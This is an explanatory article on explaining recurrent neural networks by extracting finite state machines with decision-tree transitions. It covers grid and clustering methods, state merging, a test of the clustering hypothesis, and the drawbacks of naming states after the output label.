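# Explaining recurrent neural networks with extracted state machines and decision trees

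## Recurrent networks, state machines and surrogate models

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as sentences, sensor logs or a hospital patient's hourly measurements. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its behaviour comes from weights fitted to examples during training, and neither the weights nor the hidden state mean much to a person. One way to explain the network is to build a second, readable model that produces nearly the same outputs. Since around 1990 researchers have used state machines for this purpose. A state machine has a short list of possible states and a rule for moving between them. In a more recent variant, each state has a name, such as "room occupied", and the rule for leaving it is a small decision tree.

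### The recurrent update

At step t the network combines the previous hidden state h_{t-1} with the new input x_t:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

The network applies the same function f at every step, starting from a fixed vector h_0. A second function computes the output from h_t, such as the probability that the room is occupied. Only the hidden state h_t passes from one step to the next, so an early input can affect a later output only through it. In the simplest design, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1988, the update is h_t = σ(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), where W_h and W_x are matrices of trained weights and σ maps each resulting number into a fixed range.

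Two widely used later designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates. These are multipliers between 0 and 1, computed at each step, that control how much old memory the network keeps and how much new information it adds. An LSTM also has a memory cell separate from its hidden state, so for an LSTM, h in the formula stands for both.

### Machines with finitely many states

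A state machine also has a memory, but that memory can take only finitely many values, called states. The simplest kind is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of current state and symbol. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if the last state is an accepting one.

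A state machine with four states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. The states are "no 0 just now", "one 0", "two 0s" and "failed". A 0 moves the machine to the next state in that list and a 1 returns it to the first, but the machine never leaves "failed" once it gets there. The string 1001 ends in an accepting state, while 10001 ends in "failed".

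A DFA accepts or rejects a whole string, whereas Moore and Mealy machines produce an output at every step. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state. For example, a turnstile's lamp might be red while the turnstile is locked and green while it is open. In a Mealy machine, the output depends on both the current state and the input. For example, a locked turnstile might buzz when someone pushes it but stay silent when someone drops in a coin.

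A recurrent network resembles a DFA. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues described the network's update as a mapping from state and input to next state, and noted that a DFA has an analogous mapping without the weights. In the lecture slides *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (2021), Weiss also matches h_0 to the DFA's starting state, and the classifier that reads the final hidden state to the verdict of accept or reject. But a DFA's states are discrete, while a hidden state can shift by any small amount, a contrast reflected in the title of *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991).

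Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network requires dividing the hidden space (the space of all possible hidden states) into finitely many regions, with an even grid or a clustering algorithm, and treating each region as one machine state. This step assumes the clustering hypothesis, which holds that hidden states that play the same role in the network lie close together, in groups separate from other states.

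In an invented example of this risk, the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and f averages it with each new input. The inputs 1, 1, 0 leave the state at 0.375, and the inputs 0, 1, 0 leave it at 0.25. If we divide the number line at 0.65 into "low" and "high", both sequences end in "low". After a further input of 1, the first state becomes 0.6875, which is high, and the second becomes 0.625, which is still low. A rule that predicts the next state from only "low" and the input 1 must be wrong about one of them.

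### Surrogates, fidelity and decision trees

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model built to imitate a trained network. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares surrogates with the toy models used in science and notes that a surrogate represents another model rather than a phenomenon in the world, as a toy model in physics or economics does. A surrogate that imitates a network well therefore also reproduces its mistakes.

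Surrogates need a separate measure called fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the output is correct. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), reported both for networks that classify single cases rather than sequences. On a heart-disease data set, their surrogate agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test cases. The network was right on 84.5% of the cases and the surrogate on 81.8%.

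Their surrogate was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on input features that ends in a prediction. A tree for room occupancy might first test whether the light is above 300 lux. If not, it predicts "empty". If so, it tests whether carbon dioxide is above 600 parts per million, and predicts "occupied" if it is and "empty" if it isn't. Such a tree is easy to follow by hand, but it lacks the memory that a sequence model needs.

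### A state machine with named states

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *MEME*, joined the two devices. In their construction a state machine supplies the memory, and a decision tree (or another classifier) supplies each rule for moving. They define the extracted model as a tuple (C, F_C, S, c_0):

- C is a finite set of concepts, for example {empty, occupied}.
- F_C is a set of transition functions, one per concept. The function F_c takes the new input and returns the next concept, given that the machine is now in c.
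- S maps each concept to an output, for example "empty" to 0 and "occupied" to 1.
- c_0 is the starting concept, the one whose region contains the network's initial hidden state h_0.

A concept is a human-readable description, such as "room occupied", attached to a machine state. Kazhdan and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are hard to define precisely in psychological or philosophical terms, so they treat them as units that people understand more easily than individual features, pixels or characters. They also use "concept" for the state itself, which causes confusion only when two states have the same description.

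At each step the machine moves and then gives its output:

c_t = F_{c_{t-1}}(x_t), and then y_t = S(c_t)

This is a Moore machine because the output depends only on the concept just reached. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reads the label before the transition, which would make every output one step late. In the main text, the transition comes first.) It differs from a DFA in its input. A DFA has a finite alphabet, so a table can list its transitions. No table can list every combination of temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide, but a decision tree can cover them all by splitting each range at a few thresholds. Using a separate function for each concept also keeps the trees small, since each tree has to describe only the transitions out of its own state.

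In this invented example, a state machine has two states, "empty" and "occupied", and light is its only input. It starts in "empty" and moves to "occupied" if the light is above 400 lux. From "occupied", it moves back to "empty" if the light is below 200 lux. Otherwise, it stays in its current state.

| Step | Light (lux) | Concept before | Test | Concept after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
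| 1 | 300 | empty | above 400? No | empty | 0 |
| 2 | 450 | empty | above 400? Yes | occupied | 1 |
| 3 | 300 | occupied | below 200? No | occupied | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | occupied | below 200? Yes | empty | 0 |

The reading of 300 lux occurs twice and produces a different output each time, because the machine is in a different state. A single decision tree that used only the current reading would have to give the same output both times.

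The machine's memory is still very coarse. The network's hidden state may drift for several steps inside the "occupied" region before leaving it, but the machine registers only the exit. Kazhdan and colleagues identify this as a possible source of error and compensate by letting the transition functions also use a few earlier inputs.

### From formal languages to sensor readings

The idea began with artificial grammars. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar, which can be drawn as a few nodes joined by lettered arrows. After 60,000 training strings, they tested the network on 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of which were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. They then grouped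 the hidden states by similarity, and the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of which letter the network had just read.

In the same paper, Cleeremans and colleagues also found that the hidden states within each group were further grouped by the path that had led to the node, which is information a finite automaton discards. When the network had more hidden units than the task required, it could pass the same tests without forming clear groups. Corresponding to an automaton was therefore one way for a network to get the answers right, and they found it only when the network had few hidden units to spare. The LSTM that Kazhdan and colleagues later explained on room occupancy had layers of 100 and 50 units.

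Giles and colleagues then extracted the automaton. They had a program generate a random grammar with ten states, did not look at it, and trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 of its strings. They extracted a number of DFAs from the trained networks, reduced each to its smallest equivalent form, and chose the small one that appeared repeatedly as their guess at the grammar. The guess was correct, so the DFA made no errors on strings of any length, while the networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols (usually under 1%). Giles and colleagues attributed the difference to small errors that can build up inside a network over a long string. The DFA is a good result for anyone who wants the grammar, but it is a slightly unfaithful description of the network because it leaves out the network's mistakes.

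Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Omlin and Giles treated the grid-based approach more fully in 1996. Casey proved in the same year that if a network robustly learns a regular language (one that some DFA can recognise), the structure of its hidden space must correspond to the automaton, as Ginn, Palmer and Hulden recount in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). The theorem supports extracting automata from networks only where a target automaton exists, and none is known for hospital records.

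For two decades, much of the research was limited to formal languages. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested five network designs on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over 0 and 1 that include the "no three 0s in a row" example above, and left real-world applications to future work. Extraction could fail even on these grammars. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), only the two designs that multiply hidden state and input together yielded correct DFAs for the two most complex grammars, while Elman, LSTM and GRU networks all failed.

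Kazhdan and colleagues moved to data with many continuous variables, and believed they were the first to do so. One of their networks judged whether an office was occupied from four sensor features recorded every 60 seconds. Another predicted deaths in hospital from 17 clinical variables over a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Such data have no finite alphabet and no known true grammar. Giles and colleagues could compare what they extracted with the true grammar, but an explanation extracted from the hospital network can be compared only with the network itself, so its evaluation depends much more on fidelity.

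Work on symbols has also continued, with messier data. Ginn and colleagues extract transducers, state machines that rewrite one string as another, from networks trained on the inflected words of real languages. For Cebuano and Tajik, the extracted machines were as accurate as handwritten ones. They chose Elman networks over gated ones, partly because earlier work had found it harder to extract automata from gated networks, and they altered the training to make the hidden states easier to separate. These choices are reasonable if the goal is a good transducer, but they aren't available to someone who has to explain a network already in use.

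### Inspection, debugging and verification

Jacobsson's review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2005) describes the goal of rule extraction as finding a more transparent model that mimics the network satisfactorily. The simplest way to use such a model is to read it. In the tree that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted for leaving the "occupied" state, light is the most important feature, and low light indicates an empty room. They suggest this is because people switch on the lights when they come in.

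Reading extracted rules this way can also help with debugging. A rule that relies on light will probably fail for someone who works by the light of a screen, and a reader can see this from the tree before the data includes such a person. Extracting a model during training can help too. Giles and colleagues tracked the size of the extracted DFA while a network learned the "no three 0s" language. The number of states rose, then fell, and settled at the correct four once the network had learned the grammar.

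The demand is strongest where a model must be validated before use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples. Verification in the strict sense means proving that a model always, or never, behaves in a certain way. This can be quick for a finite machine. To prove that the invented machine above always outputs 0 after a reading below 200 lux, whatever came earlier, one only has to check the rules for "empty" and "occupied". A network has no such list of cases to check. A proof about the machine applies to the network only on sequences where the two agree, and a high fidelity score on a test set cannot guarantee that they agree on other sequences.

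## Dividing the hidden space into discrete states

To extract a state machine, a researcher runs the trained network on many sequences and records the hidden state after every step. This can produce thousands of vectors, nearly all different, while the machine should have only a handful of states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The researcher groups the vectors, then fills in the transition table by finding, for each group and input symbol, the group that contains the network's next hidden state. Finally, the researcher minimises the machine by merging any states that would produce the same outputs for any further input.

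Minimisation doesn't change which strings the machine accepts, and it always produces the same smallest DFA for a given language. Starting with too many groups therefore does little harm. Grouping vectors that lead to different outputs on the same later input is worse, because minimisation can merge states but can't split them.

### Equal-width grids

The oldest method cuts the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which divides the hidden space into box-shaped cells. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives the standard account. A network with m hidden units has q^m cells. Three units with two intervals each give 8 cells, and six units with three intervals each give 729. A network with 100 units has about 1.3 × 10^30 cells even when q is 2.

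The network never enters most of these cells, so the method searches only the ones it reaches. The search begins in the cell that contains h_0 and feeds the network each input symbol in turn. If the resulting hidden state falls in a new cell, that cell becomes a machine state and the search continues from there. If the cell is already a machine state, the search adds a transition to it and stops exploring that branch.

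The one-number network from the earlier example starts at 0 and averages its hidden state with each new input. If q is 3, the cells are "low" (below 1/3), "middle" and "high" (2/3 and above).

- From 0, an input of 0 leaves the state at 0, which is low. An input of 1 moves it to 0.5, which is middle and new.
- From 0.5, an input of 0 leads to 0.25, which is low. An input of 1 leads to 0.75, which is high and new.
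- From 0.75, an input of 0 leads to 0.375, which is middle, and an input of 1 leads to 0.875, which is high.

No new cells remain, so the machine has three states and six arrows.

Nobody has a rule for choosing q in advance. A coarse grid groups vectors that should be separate, and a fine one can greatly increase the number of states, so researchers try several values. Different settings can give different machines. Omlin and Giles note that their algorithm can extract several automata consistent with the training strings, which leaves the researcher to choose among them. The method worked on the small networks of the 1990s, but when Marzouk applied it to networks with 50 to 150 hidden units, it performed poorly and took far too long on the larger ones.

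### k-means clustering

A grid ignores where the vectors actually lie. The k-means algorithm puts its groups, or clusters, where the vectors are:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and place k centres among the vectors.
2. Assign each vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Suppose there are five one-number hidden states, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, with k = 2 and centres that start at 0.1 and 0.2. In the first round, 0.1 belongs to the first centre and the other four belong to the second, which moves to their average, 0.575. Now 0.2 and 0.3 are closer to the first centre, so they change cluster. The centres move to 0.2 and 0.9, after which nothing changes.

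In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) describe one way to turn the clusters into a state machine. They record the hidden state after every prefix (initial part) of every sample string, and whether the network accepts that prefix. The cluster that contains the network's starting hidden state becomes the starting state. A cluster is accepting if the network accepts most of the prefixes in it. For each cluster and symbol, the transition leads to the cluster that contains most of the next hidden states.

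They set k to 20 for the seven Tomita grammars, none of which needs nearly that many states, and found that the exact number made little difference. Marzouk describes a general rule of choosing a larger k than necessary and letting minimisation remove the extra states. This doesn't always work. Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct DFA with k-means for the first six grammars, but for the seventh they got a one-state machine that was right on 57% of test strings, about as good as guessing.

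### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis's method needs no k. It starts with a prefix tree, a machine with one state for every prefix of every sample string. This gives far too many states, so the method then merges them. Consider the language of repeated "ab", which contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. The single sample string abab gives a tree of five states in a row, for the empty string, a, ab, aba and abab. The tree classifies these five strings correctly, but it rejects ababab, which is in the language, because it has no path for that string.

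Each state in the tree also has a hidden vector, the one the network computes after that prefix. Two states merge if they meet both of these conditions:

- the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both;
- the cosine similarity of their vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the network treats ab and abab like the empty string, the states for these three strings merge, and so do the states for a and aba. The five-state row becomes a two-state loop that accepts ababab and every longer repetition of ab.

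The extracted machine depends heavily on the tolerance κ. For this language, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict κ of 0.01 gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two. A value this small also has a theoretical justification. The method assumes that training pushes each of a network's 100 hidden units close to either −1 or +1. Two vectors of exact −1s and +1s that differ in one unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart.

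With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita grammars in every run. On the seventh, where k-means failed, it averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the correct DFA in three of five runs. All the networks tested were Elman networks. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that an LSTM can count, which requires infinitely many states, so a DFA extracted from one may only approximate it. This warning applies to Kazhdan and colleagues' room-occupancy LSTM.

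### Using the network's decisions to set the number of states

The number of states is easier to choose for formal languages because they need so few. For a network that classifies news or comments, nobody knows how many to expect. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate the number from the probabilities that the network outputs after each step. They summarize each step's output as a decision pattern, which lists the most probable classes and which of several equal intervals each probability falls in.

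In one example, a network reads an image of a digit row by row. A third of the way through, the most probable digits are 7 (0.52) and 1 (0.41). Halfway through, they are 0 (0.63) and 9 (0.35), and at the end 8 has a probability of 0.98. If a pattern records the two most probable digits and whether each probability is below or above 0.5, these are three different patterns. If the network gave 7 a probability of 0.60 and 1 a probability of 0.35 on another image, it would repeat the first pattern.

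The number of distinct patterns across the training data sets the number of clusters. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the vectors, and the resulting clusters, rather than the patterns, are the states. The vectors can be either hidden states or output probabilities, and clustering output probabilities requires no access to the network's internals.

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity on ten data sets from a sequence-prediction competition. Their machines averaged 0.75, compared with 0.59 for a method that learns by querying the network. They also tested an LSTM of 128 units that labelled comments as toxic or not, with a vocabulary of nearly 25,000 words. Fidelity there was 0.86, which means the machine and the network disagreed on about one comment in seven. Using output probabilities alone, fidelity was 0.83.

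### When one state and one symbol lead to two successors

Grouping hidden-state vectors creates conflicting transitions. Suppose the network reads the symbol 1 a hundred times while its hidden state is in group A, and the next hidden state falls in group B 70 times and in group C 30 times. A deterministic machine can have only one transition from A on the symbol 1.

The simplest solution, which Marzouk describes as common, is to take the majority and point the arrow to B. The machine is then wrong about the next state in 30 of those 100 cases, and an error at one step can carry over to later steps. The grid search never records a conflict because it tests only the first vector to reach each cell, but other vectors in the same cell may still behave differently. In state merging, a merged state can keep two arrows for the same symbol, which makes the machine a nondeterministic automaton. A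 standard construction can turn it into an equivalent DFA.

Zhang and colleagues keep the transition frequencies in a weighted automaton. It stores a table for each symbol, with entries such as 0.7 for A to B and 0.3 for A to C, and tracks a probability for every state instead of a single current state. In a 42-state machine for news classification, the word "health" moves most of the probability into two states, one of which has a 94% chance of giving the label "health". A reader can follow this, but it takes more work than following a single transition.

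A conflict may also mean that the state has lost useful history. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried defining each state as a pair of the current group and the previous one. If the vectors that go from A to C mostly entered A from a different group than the rest, the pair separates them. This raised average fidelity on the ten data sets from 0.75 to 0.83. Kazhdan and colleagues similarly let transition functions use a few earlier inputs.

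In natural language, many state-word pairs never occur in the sample, so the extracted automaton has no transition for them. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, identify this sparsity as a major cause of imprecise extraction. They fill each gap with the transitions of the most similar word seen in that state. On a question-classification task, this gave a fidelity of 0.77, compared with 0.50 when they spread the probability evenly over all states.

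Another option is to split A in two, and some methods do so whenever a query to the network exposes an error.

### Why discrete states form during training

The usual training procedure does not require a network to have discrete states. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training sequences, and a network could reduce those errors by memorising the sequences. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted an automaton at every stage of training to study how discrete states form.

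Their task was streaming parity: after each symbol, output 0 if the number of 1s so far is even, and 1 if it is odd. Two states are enough, since a 1 switches between them and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on all sequences of up to ten symbols, and it then solved sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

To extract the automaton, they treated the hidden vector after each sequence as a state and merged two states only if their vectors were within a tiny distance of each other. This is much stricter than clustering. If two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network must treat them identically from then on.

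At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree (2,047 states for sequences of up to ten symbols), with a separate state for each training sequence. At this stage the network had memorised its data. States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero. Once enough had merged for every arrow to lead back to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error on sequences of all lengths dropped at the same moment.

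Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two sequences should give the same output, but the network is right about the first and wrong about the second. Outputs change smoothly with the hidden state, so moving the second sequence's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the right answer. Training can therefore reduce the error by pulling the two hidden states together.

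They worked this out for a simplified model in which two nearby vectors can move freely. At the end of training, the squared distance between them is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs differ when the same symbols follow both sequences. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of training data and with how strongly the outputs initially respond to the gap between the vectors. If the correct outputs ever differ, B and d² are both above zero, so the two states stay apart. If they always agree, B is zero, and the formula gives d² = 0 whenever A is negative.

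For a network that starts with small weights, the condition for merging becomes roughly

C < N · G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and C is an unknown constant. G is below 1 and measures how much the initial network shrinks distances at each step. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the factor G^(n−m) is 4 for sequences of two symbols and 256 for sequences of eight. Longer sequences should therefore merge more easily.

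The experiments were consistent with this. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged belonged to sequences whose correct outputs would be the same whatever inputs followed, and merging began only above a certain sequence length. Many short sequences kept separate states, so the final automaton had far more than two states, though minimisation reduced it to the correct two. A well-trained network may therefore hold several copies of the same state, which is why choosing a generous k is sound advice.

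However, merging depends on the training conditions. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, every network fitted its training sequences, but accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. The networks with chance accuracy still had their trees, and no small machine could be extracted from them. Merrill and Tsilivis had earlier seen a milder version of this. Their networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the data, but on most of the grammars, further training reduced the number of states in the extracted machine. On the sixth Tomita grammar, further training also let them recover the DFA from fewer strings.

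Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour on tasks defined by random automata. They caution that an automaton may not fully describe a network trained on more complex or continuous data.

### Testing the clustering hypothesis

Researchers relied on the clustering hypothesis for three decades before anyone tested it at scale. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues did so in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), using languages whose true automata they knew. They used 59 regular languages, of which 30 came from random DFAs, 24 from random Moore machines and five from earlier research. For each language, they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network in three sizes, with two networks per setting. They kept the 1,350 of these 1,416 networks that were at least 80% accurate. Another 600 networks, trained on 15 context-free languages, brought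 the total to 1,950.

They ran each network alongside the true automaton on 2,000 strings. This gave about 10,000 hidden vectors, each labelled with the automaton's state at that moment. They then clustered the vectors without using the labels and checked whether all the vectors in each cluster had the same label.

Their measure is an ambiguity score based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a cluster k,

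amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) · log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k)

where n_k is the number of vectors in the cluster, n_qk is the number of those that belong to true state q, and |Q| is the number of states in the true automaton. The score is 0 if the cluster contains one true state and 1 if it contains all of them equally. To score a whole clustering, they average over the clusters, weighted by size.

Take a cluster of 100 vectors, 90 from one true state and 10 from another, when the true automaton has only those two states. The logarithm then has base 2, and the ambiguity is

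−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47

The same cluster scores 0.23 if the true automaton has four states, because the base of the logarithm changes. Scores for automata of different sizes therefore aren't strictly comparable. The score also doesn't account for the number of clusters. This is sensible when a network has redundant copies of a state, but a method could score a perfect 0 by giving every vector its own cluster.

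The table shows results for some of the methods, where n is the number of true states. Logistic regression uses the true labels to find the best flat boundaries between states, so it serves as a benchmark for the clustering methods. DBSCAN and OPTICS identify dense regions. Mean shift finds peaks in density, and it finds more of them with a narrower bandwidth.

| Method | Regular: perfect results (of 1,350) | Regular: mean weighted ambiguity | Regular: mean number of clusters | Context-free: perfect results (of 600) |
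|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,235 | 0.004 | 8 | 43 |
| k-means, k = n | 49 | 0.395 | 8.5 | 0 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 783 | 0.018 | 67 | 10 |
| DBSCAN, distance 1.5 | 639 | 0.050 | 99 | 12 |
| OPTICS | 16 | 0.134 | 156 | 0 |
| Mean shift, 1/4 bandwidth | 1,296 | 0.011 | 136 | 78 |
| Mean shift, 1/8 bandwidth | 1,331 | 0.005 | 391 | 260 |

On regular languages, flat boundaries could separate the true states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the hidden vectors nearly always contain the state information, but finding it without labels is harder. With exactly as many clusters as true states, k-means succeeded in under 4% of cases, and with eight times as many, in only 58%. Mean shift with the narrowest bandwidth did best, but it sometimes produced over 1,400 clusters from roughly 2,500 vectors. Muškardin and colleagues, who gave this slow method a quarter of the data, accept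 that such clusters hardly group anything.

The hypothesis therefore holds for most networks that are accurate on regular languages, but in a weaker form than its name suggests, because a true state usually corresponds to several clusters. More accurate networks also had clearer clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. GRUs had the clearest clusters, and Elman networks whose units have no upper limit had the least clear.

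Context-free languages, such as the set of correctly matched brackets, are the next step up in complexity. No finite automaton can recognise matched brackets, because it would need unlimited memory to keep track of the open ones. The true machine for a context-free language is a pushdown automaton, which has a finite set of locations and a stack of symbols. On these languages, k-means with the large k was perfect for only 10 of the 600 networks, and its mean ambiguity rose from 0.018 to 0.245. These figures come from comparing clusters with locations alone, but taking the stack's length or top symbol into account raised the number of perfect results only to 16.

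Poor training doesn't explain the drop, since all 600 networks were over 80% accurate and the correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was almost exactly zero. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not a reliable way to analyse networks that process natural language. They expect ambiguity to be even higher in those networks, but can't test this because natural language has no true automaton to provide the labels.

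They also left out very large networks. The evidence on larger networks is less direct because it concerns the extracted machines rather than the clusters. Marzouk found that DFAs extracted with k-means from networks of up to 150 units remained accurate on strings beyond those used for extraction, but the networks were trained on the small Tomita grammars. Zhang and colleagues achieved a fidelity of 0.86 on toxic comments, which suggests that impure clusters can still be useful on natural language.

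### Kolen's objection

John Kolen questioned the whole approach in *Fool's Gold* (1993). Muškardin and colleagues cite him as warning that dividing the hidden space inevitably loses information. The more serious worry is that dividing a continuous system into pieces can make it look like a state machine whose structure comes more from the divisions than from the system.

For example, dividing the averaging network's hidden space into two, three or ten equal cells gives a machine with two, three or ten states. None of these machines has any conflicts, because equal intervals happen to suit this network, so the transition tables give no reason to prefer one machine over another. The network itself has no fixed number of states. Its hidden number depends on every input so far, with older inputs counting less, and a finer grid records more of that history.

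In other networks, the loss of information leads to errors. Two vectors in the same cell are close but not identical, and the errors depend on whether the network brings them together or drives them apart. Marzouk expresses this with a constant L, such that one step multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most L. With L = 2, a gap of 0.01 can grow to 1.28 in seven steps, and the two vectors may then be in different parts of the space. With L below 1, small differences within a cell fade, but so does the network's memory of early inputs, so it can't solve a task such as parity, where the first symbol always matters.

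One reply is that the network's outputs limit the choice of machine. Suppose the averaging network outputs 1 when its hidden number is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The machines with two, four and ten cells then all minimise to the same two-state machine, which records whether the last input was a 1. The three-cell machine is recognisably faulty, because its middle cell contains some vectors for which the network outputs 1 and others for which it outputs 0.

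In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici present an extraction algorithm called CrySSMEx. It starts with a single state, then repeatedly splits any state whose output or next state is ambiguous and merges states that the data give no reason to separate, until the machine is deterministic. The resulting partition depends more on what the network does with its hidden vectors than on how close together they are.

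The algorithm was tested on a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple sentences, using 200 test sentences. The early machines, with five and seven states, were readable. They showed, for instance, that the network handled unfamiliar sentences by predicting "that" after almost every noun. The algorithm needed 38 rounds to produce a deterministic machine, and even then it was deterministic only for the 200 test sentences. This machine was more accurate but very hard to read, partly because a transition that occurred only once in the data counted as much as any other.

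The parity study is a stronger reply to Kolen's worry, though it applies to fewer networks. When training has pulled vectors together until they nearly coincide, any reasonable partition will put them in the same group, so the states are a property of the network and not of the partition. Other researchers try to get the same result by building clustering layers or quantised bottlenecks into the network. The tests on regular languages also weaken Kolen's worry, because the true states there came from a known automaton and not from the partition, but the results on context-free languages support it.

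When no true automaton is known, a researcher can still extract machines using several different partitions and check whether they agree. Giles and colleagues did something similar when they trusted the small DFA that kept reappearing.

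## Giving the states human-readable names

Clustering produces numbered groups of vectors. A rule such as "Cluster 0 moves to cluster 1 when the light rises above 400 lux" explains little until someone works out what the two clusters mean. For networks that classify images, researchers often show typical pictures from each cluster, such as paws or ears. Kazhdan and colleagues argue that typical examples don't suit sensor and hospital data. Few people could recognise a type of patient from two days of clinical readings. Their method takes the names from the network's outputs instead.

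### Majority labelling

Take a cluster k with p hidden vectors. Each vector has a label, which is the class the network predicts from it. If n_k(l) is the number of vectors in the cluster with label l, the naming rule is:

MaL_k = the label l with the largest n_k(l)

MaLR_k = n_k(MaL_k) / p

c_k = the class name of MaL_k if MaLR_k > θ, and "uncertain" otherwise

MaL_k is the majority label in cluster k, and MaLR_k is the share of the cluster with that label. Kazhdan and colleagues set the threshold θ to 0.8 because it worked well in practice, and left a more principled choice to future work.

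In an invented example, the network predicts "occupied" from 184 of the 200 vectors in cluster A. This is a share of 0.92, so the method names the cluster "occupied". In cluster B, the network predicts "occupied" from 35 of the 50 vectors and "empty" from the other 15. The majority share is 0.70, so the method names the cluster "uncertain". Whatever a cluster's name, the method uses its majority label as the output, so the machine outputs "occupied" in both states. In state B, this output contradicts the network on 15 of the 50 vectors.

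The name "uncertain" is slightly misleading, because it means that the cluster contains a mixture of answers, not that the network has low confidence. If the network gave a 51% probability of "occupied" for every vector in a cluster, the share would be 1 and the name would be "occupied". A cluster that mixed very confident answers of both kinds would be named "uncertain".

The rule also needs a prediction at every step. The room-occupancy network produces one, but the hospital network learned to predict only at the end of the 48 hours. Kazhdan and colleagues assume they can generate labels for the earlier steps. If those labels come from applying the output layer early, a name for a patient's tenth hour depends on a prediction that training never corrected.

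### More clusters without more names

Kazhdan and colleagues repeated the naming with different numbers of clusters:

| Clusters | Room occupancy | Hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uncertain | uncertain |
| 2 | empty, occupied | healthy, sick |
| 3 | names repeat | healthy, uncertain, sick |
| 4 | names repeat | names repeat |

The first row confirms that the clustering can produce the label "uncertain". The hospital task included only patients for whom the network's output was below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the network was confident about all of them. Putting all the vectors into a single cluster still gave "uncertain". The "uncertain" cluster in the third row may be more meaningful. It probably contains many hidden states from earlier in the patients' stays, before the network became confident.

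They kept the largest number of clusters that still gave each cluster a distinct name, which was two for room occupancy and three for hospital mortality. But a task with two classes can have at most three names under this rule, one for each class plus "uncertain", and the hospital machine had already reached that limit. Repeated names therefore don't show that the extra clusters were redundant, and the rule may have kept the machine smaller than the network's behaviour required. The rule also conflicts with the usual advice to start with a generous number of clusters.

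### Names that repeat the answer

The main weakness of majority labelling is that a name taken from the output class describes what the network will predict, not what it has detected in the input. Saying that the network predicts "occupied" because it is in the state "occupied" is nearly circular, so most of the explanation has to come from the transition rules. The hospital names are riskier because they sound like diagnoses. "Sick" means only that the network predicts death, but a reader could easily think the network has detected an illness.

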